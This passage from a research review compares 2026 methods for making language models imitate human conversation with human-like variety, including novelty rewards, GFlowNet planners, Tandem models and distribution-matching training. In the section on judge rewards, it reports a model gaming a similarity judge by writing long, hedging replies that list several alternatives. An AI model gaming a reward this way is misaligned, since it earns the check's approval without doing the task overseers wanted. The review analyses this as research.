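The novelty reward reduced stickiness from 0.57 to 0.42. Rewarding breadth, measured as the entropy of the tactics within one reply, raised stickiness to 0.86. It also made the model talk about itself more, raising the judge's score for self-orientation from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5, probably because self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics.

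MINT did not beat every alternative on repetition, although Zhan and colleagues report that it surpassed them all on both empathy and repetition. Listing the tactics used in earlier turns and asking the untrained model to prioritise others gave a stickiness of 0.40. The same prompt reduced the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's stickiness from 0.51 to 0.40, while MINT left it at 0.51. MINT's advantage over the prompt was in the empathy scores.

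MINT did reduce the models' repetition relative to chance. The 4B model's stickiness was about 0.10 above chance before training and about 0.05 below it afterward. In the 1.7B model, the excess over chance fell from 0.06 to 0.01. Human supporters are 0.07 above chance, so by this rough calculation the 4B model now avoids repetition in a way that people do not. It still uses more than twice as many tactics per turn as people, which keeps its overall stickiness well above theirs.

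In other ways, MINT moved the model further from human supporters. Its replies became eight times as long as theirs. Its score for encouraging the other person to say more rose from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5, while people scored 1.62. An average so close to the maximum suggests that nearly every reply ends with an invitation to say more, which could itself become repetitive.

The model never continued its own conversations in this test, because the other person's recorded next message would make no sense after a different reply. Zhan and colleagues considered live tests with distressed people too risky without safeguards. This gap is important because the novelty reward compares only neighbouring turns. A model could earn the reward by giving advice and validation in one turn, questions and paraphrases in the next, and then repeating the cycle. Its stickiness would be zero, but users would soon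 notice the pattern.

### Planning the moves before the words

A plan for the whole conversation can prevent such alternation. In *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026), a small network plans who speaks in each turn and which move they make. A language model then writes one utterance for each step of the plan.

The planner is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to sample each complete plan with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose there are only two possible plans, with rewards of 3 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually choose the first plan every time, while a GFlowNet should choose it 75 percent of the time. It learns by minimising

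loss = [ln Z + Σ ln p(move) − ln R(plan)]²,

where the sum is the log-probability of the plan's moves, R is the reward, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all plans. In the example, Z should be 4. If the network gives each plan a probability of 50 percent, the loss is 0.16 for the first plan and 0.48 for the second. At 75 and 25 percent, both losses are zero.

The reward has two parts, both based on real conversations. The first scores the whole plan on features such as the share of hints or how long the student stays confused, using a mixture of bell curves fitted to real lessons. Because the mixture has several peaks, several styles of lesson can score well. The second scores each move by how often people make it after the previous move.

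Sampling in proportion to a reward reproduces the human mixture only if the reward is proportional to human frequencies. Suppose three-quarters of real lessons are of one type, and both parts of the reward favour that type by 3 to 1. Their product favours it by 9 to 1, so 90 percent of the plans are of that type. The planner can weaken either part with a weight, but someone has to choose the weights well.

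Asthana and colleagues trained planners on 2,500 maths lessons, in which annotators had labelled 24 kinds of move, and on 1,040 emotional-support conversations. They compared the GFlowNet with a planner trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward and with a language model that wrote whole conversations after reading three real examples.

The first measure in the table is the JS divergence between real and generated moves, given the previous move. The other two measure how well a classifier separates real lessons from generated ones using summary statistics, such as message lengths and the frequency of each move. A score of 0 means no separation, and 100 means perfect separation. The last column leaves out the length statistics, which depend mostly on the model that writes the words.

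| Source of the lessons | Divergence of move transitions | Detectability, all statistics | Detectability, without lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lessons | 0.063 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, prompted | 0.367 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| Reinforcement learning plan, GPT-5.6-Terra words | 0.267 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| GFlowNet plan, GPT-5.6-Terra words | 0.145 | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| Real plan, Gemini 2.5 Flash words | 0.065 | 44.5 | 2.7 |

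Of the three methods, the GFlowNet came closest to real lessons, but the classifier still detected its output easily. The last row uses plans taken from real lessons to show how much better a planner could do. Even with those plans, the text written by a language model was detectably different from real lessons.

The GFlowNet mainly improved variety across conversations. With Gemini writing the words, 89 percent of real lessons were close to a lesson generated with the GFlowNet, compared with 50 percent for reinforcement learning, which mostly produced one style of lesson, and 67 percent for prompting. The GFlowNet's greater range also led to more lessons unlike any real one, about 12 percent compared with fewer than 1 percent for reinforcement learning, by a threshold that 5 percent of real lessons also exceed.

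These comparisons share a weakness, which is that the move statistics for planned lessons describe the plan, and Asthana and colleagues did not check whether the text followed it. The GFlowNet's divergence is 0.145 with either language model because the calculation doesn't use the generated text. If the plan calls for a joke and the language model writes a polite hint, the move is still counted as a joke.

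In an indirect test that does involve the words, the researchers trained classifiers on generated lessons to predict what happened in real ones. For predicting whether the student's confusion was resolved, training on GFlowNet lessons gave an F1 of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for prompted lessons and 0.79 for real ones. For predicting whether the lesson drifted off topic, training on generated lessons gave only 0.48 to 0.50, while always guessing the more common answer gives 0.48. That baseline implies that fewer than one in ten real lessons drifts off topic. Training on real lessons gave 0.89, so drift is predictable, but the generated lessons apparently did not reproduce it in a recognisable form.

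The results for emotional support are weaker. The GFlowNet's move transitions were again the closest to those in real conversations, with a divergence of 0.015 compared with 0.108 for reinforcement learning. But when GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the words, the classifier detected GFlowNet conversations slightly more easily than reinforcement learning ones (97.4 compared with 94.2). In a separate sample-based test, 41 percent of these GFlowNet conversations were unlike any real one, compared with 12 percent of the prompted ones.

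The method is also better suited to producing synthetic training data than to live conversation, because the plan settles both speakers' moves in advance. A live tutor would need to choose each move after hearing the student. Developers could adapt the planner for this, since it already chooses moves one at a time, but they would need a reliable way to label what the student had just done.

### Letting a base model write and an assistant choose

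Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that developers should simulate people with base models, without further training. A base model has learned from many authors and uses the conversation so far to infer what sort of person is speaking. Assistant training replaces this mixture of speakers with one consistent voice.

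One of their tests compares how well a model predicts human replies with how well it predicts its own. For a perfect imitator, the two perplexities would be about equal. On Reddit threads, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a perplexity of 32.2 on human replies and only 2.8 on its own, so its predictions were far more confident than their accuracy justified. The base version had 12.9 on human replies and 16.5 on its own, so its replies were somewhat less predictable than people's. Forward KL is supposed to favour this kind of error.

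The difference affects behaviour as well as wording. In a trip-planning task, each simulated user had a list of private preferences. Human users expressed 0.9 of them per message and base models 0.9 to 1.2, while instruction-tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6. When greeted with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human user returned the greeting, while an instruction-tuned model immediately asked for outdoor seating and COVID precautions.

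But base models sometimes write replies that don't belong in the conversation, and they can lose track of what the speaker wants. Kang and colleagues address this with Tandem models, in which the base model writes several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one and copies it exactly. The instruction-tuned model can therefore reject a faulty reply in any turn, which isn't possible when one simulator is chosen for the whole conversation. It cannot rewrite the replies in its own style.

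How much variety survives depends on how the assistant chooses among candidates. The tutor model from the first section spends 10 percent of its turns on a move no human tutor makes and divides the rest in human proportions. If the assistant accepts the first candidate that isn't absurd, it removes the odd move and leaves exactly 40 percent questions, 30 percent hints, 20 percent praise and 10 percent jokes. If it instead picks the best of four candidates and always ranks questions highest, the tutor will ask a question 83 percent of the time.

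Kang and colleagues tried both kinds of rule. One accepts the first candidate that meets every criterion in a list, and the other plans the next turn and scores the candidates against the plan. The table shows results for a Tandem model in which Qwen3-14B chose among replies from the base model Mistral-Small-24B. Each model replied eight times to each context. The first three columns give the Vendi Score, the effective number of different replies among the eight. The last column gives how far the model's mix of moves on MultiWOZ is from people's, measured as the square root of the JS divergence.

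| Who writes the reply | Reddit | WildChat | MultiWOZ | Distance from human moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base model | 6.20 | 5.98 | 5.07 | 0.181 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 5.08 | 5.54 | 3.86 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.33 | 3.27 | 2.31 | 0.184 |
| Tandem model | 5.44 | 5.06 | 3.95 | 0.088 |

The Tandem model's mix of moves was much closer to the human mix than either of its components' was. It was also far more varied than Qwen3-14B writing alone. But selection removed some of the base model's variety in every dataset, and on WildChat the Tandem model was less varied than the instruction-tuned Mistral. Kang and colleagues therefore overstate its diversity when they describe it as near the base model's.

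Base models' advantage is also less consistent for moves than for wording. On MultiWOZ, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models matched people's mix of moves more closely than their base versions did, with distances of 0.107 against 0.168 for the smaller model and 0.119 against 0.175 for the larger.

As with MINT, every reply followed a human conversation history, so these results do not show whether a Tandem model would repeat itself over a whole conversation. An assistant that checked for repetition could in principle break a loop if at least one candidate differed from the earlier replies, but it could not restore a behaviour that the base model never produced.

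Tandem models might also help with simulated students, who tend to know too much. Kang and colleagues are exploring a version in which the assistant estimates the probability that someone with the student's background would know a fact. If a reply used the fact, the assistant would accept it with that probability, and otherwise ask the base model to answer without the fact. This would restore realistic gaps in knowledge only if the estimates were accurate.

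### Rewarding human replies or a judge's approval

For a model that does need training, the reward could be the probability it gives to real replies or a judge's rating of the replies it writes. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares the two by training Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on 76,052 examples from DailyDialog, a collection of short everyday conversations written by people.

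Another copy of the same small model compared each generated reply with the recorded one, scoring how similar they were in meaning and whether the generated reply contained all the same information. The likelihood method was ordinary SFT. The researchers also tried both rewards with a model that reasons in writing before it replies.

Reasoning complicates the likelihood method, because the probability of a reply is an average over every line of thought the model might have had. There are too many to add up, so Gandhi and colleagues maximise a lower bound:

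ln [average of p(reply given thought)] ≥ average of ln p(reply given thought).

If two thoughts are equally likely, and the recorded reply has probability 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other, the left side is −1.39 and the right side is −1.61. Training raises the right side by making the recorded reply more likely after each sampled thought, and by making thoughts more likely if they helped predict the reply.

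This bound affects variety in a way the paper does not discuss. Suppose a tutor model chooses its next move while thinking, picking each move exactly as often as human tutors do, and then follows that choice 97 percent of the time. Its replies would have almost the human mix of moves, but its average score would be −3.2 because its thoughts would usually commit it to a different move from the one the human tutor made. A model that left every option open while thinking, and chose in human proportions only when replying, would score −1.28. The method therefore discourages a model from settling on a move before it replies.

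The table shows the average log-probability of human replies that the model had not trained on, where higher is better. The last column shows how often two annotators preferred the model's reply to the human's across 100 conversations. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent.

| Training | Log-probability of human replies | Annotators preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
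| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the model became worse at predicting people. Its replies grew long and full of reassurance, and some offered several alternative replies in parentheses. This happened because the model had no access to the person's actual reply and could earn a high reward by covering many possibilities at once, which reasoning made it better at doing.

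A stronger judge might have helped, since the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but that model was too expensive to use in training. Even a perfect judge of similarity would not reward a model for reproducing the mix of replies humans give, because the model would score highest by always giving the reply that is most similar, on average, to the recorded one.

Gandhi and colleagues did not measure variety. Log-probability is indirect evidence of it, since a model that had stopped producing many human replies would give them very low probabilities. The annotators' choices are weaker evidence, because they judged one pair of replies at a time and the difference between 47.25 and 49.75 percent could easily be due to chance.

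*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, published five months later, reached a different conclusion about judges. It reports that a judge-based reward beat both likelihood training and a similarity reward in chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions. The judge scores how hard it is to distinguish the generated reply from the real user's, given that user's history. A reply can score well without resembling the recorded one, so the reward does not encourage a model to cover every possible reply.

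Such a judge can still reward narrow behaviour if it scores one reply at a time. Suppose it compares a model's move with a human tutor's and always picks the more common one. A model that only asks questions would tie with the 40 percent of human turns that are questions and beat the rest, so with ties split evenly, the judge would take it for the human 80 percent of the time. Kang and colleagues make this argument about a Turing test in which judges took a GPT model for the human about 70 percent of the time. They propose a discriminator trained on both human and model replies and updated whenever the generator changes, as in DIAL. If the model only asks questions, the updated discriminator learns to treat questions as a sign of the model, which removes the advantage.

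### Matching whole distributions

A training method can also compare the model's range of output directly with the human range. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) adds such a comparison to ordinary cross-entropy training. The method represents each continuation of a text as a list of numbers, called features, and penalises the squared difference between the average features of the model's continuations and the average features of human continuations in the same context.

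This can be done with the single recorded human reply to each context. Comparing the model's average with that reply adds only the natural variability of human replies, which training cannot change, as with cross-entropy.

In the simplest case, each feature marks one possible next token, or one move in the tutor example. The penalty is then

Σ [model(x) − human(x)]²,

which, like cross-entropy, is lowest at the human mixture. It is 0.12 for the tutor collapsed toward questions, but only 0.014 for the one that never jokes. On its own, it would do little to protect rare behaviour. Cross-entropy makes up for this, since its penalty for never joking is infinite.

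*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* describes another method with the same aim, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT). Rosmine has not published the algorithm and offers to train other people's models with it, so outside researchers cannot check how it works. The report's main measure of success is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares three average similarities:

MMD² = similarity within human texts + similarity within model texts − 2 × similarity between the two.

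A model whose texts are all alike has a high second term, which raises MMD. Varied nonsense also raises MMD, because it makes the third term low. If similarity is 1 for matching moves and 0 otherwise, this formula reduces to the sum of squares above. But DFT's evaluation pools texts from all prompts, so it would not detect a model that always answers the same prompt in the same way.

Rosmine compared DFT with the best result SFT achieved on each measure at any setting, which is a demanding baseline because no single SFT model achieved all of those results. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, DFT lowered the MMD score from 0.037 to 0.018. A judge model chose its texts over human ones 40 percent of the time, up from about 25 percent with SFT. Self-BLEU, which here measures similarity between texts written for different prompts, was 0.061 for human writing, 0.063 for DFT, and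 0.079 for SFT at a temperature of 0.9.

These are large improvements on several measures, but all the texts were web pages, so the results give no evidence about repetition between turns or rare conversational moves. Gandhi and colleagues' result is more relevant to transcripts and easier to reproduce, although they did not measure variety.

### When more variety is less human

Raising the temperature can make almost any model's output more varied, but past a certain point the extra variety is gibberish. A useful method has to add human variety while adding fewer errors than a higher temperature would.

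DFT seems to achieve this to some extent. With SFT at a temperature of 0.9, stray non-English characters appeared in 9.1 percent of texts, and 29.9 percent of texts had at least three sentences in a row that began with the same word. With DFT, the figures were 8.1 and 18.6 percent. DFT therefore came much closer to the human rate of repeated openings, 17.4 percent, with a similar rate of stray characters. Most of the human repetition came from lists, such as a series of questions beginning with "How", so a model that eliminated it would write less like people. DFT still produced stray characters about 80 times as often as people did.

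The Tandem results also suggest that some variety is worth losing. On MultiWOZ, selection reduced the effective number of replies from 5.07 to 3.95, but the mix of moves became more human and MAUVE rose from 0.67 to 0.87. Some of the base model's variety probably came from replies that no user would have given. The MAUVE result is not robust, though. When the same assistant chose among replies from a different base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, MAUVE fell from 0.71 to 0.40. The sample of 807 contexts was also small for this measure, and most replies were short.

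Nobody knows which of those effective numbers is closer to the human one, because the dataset has only one human reply per context. A customer who has just heard that a table is booked might say many different things, while one asked for a postcode has few sensible options. A method that adds the same amount of variety in both cases would be wrong for at least one. Researchers could collect eight human replies to each of a few hundred contexts and calculate the same score. They could then judge whether a method had restored human variety or exceeded it.
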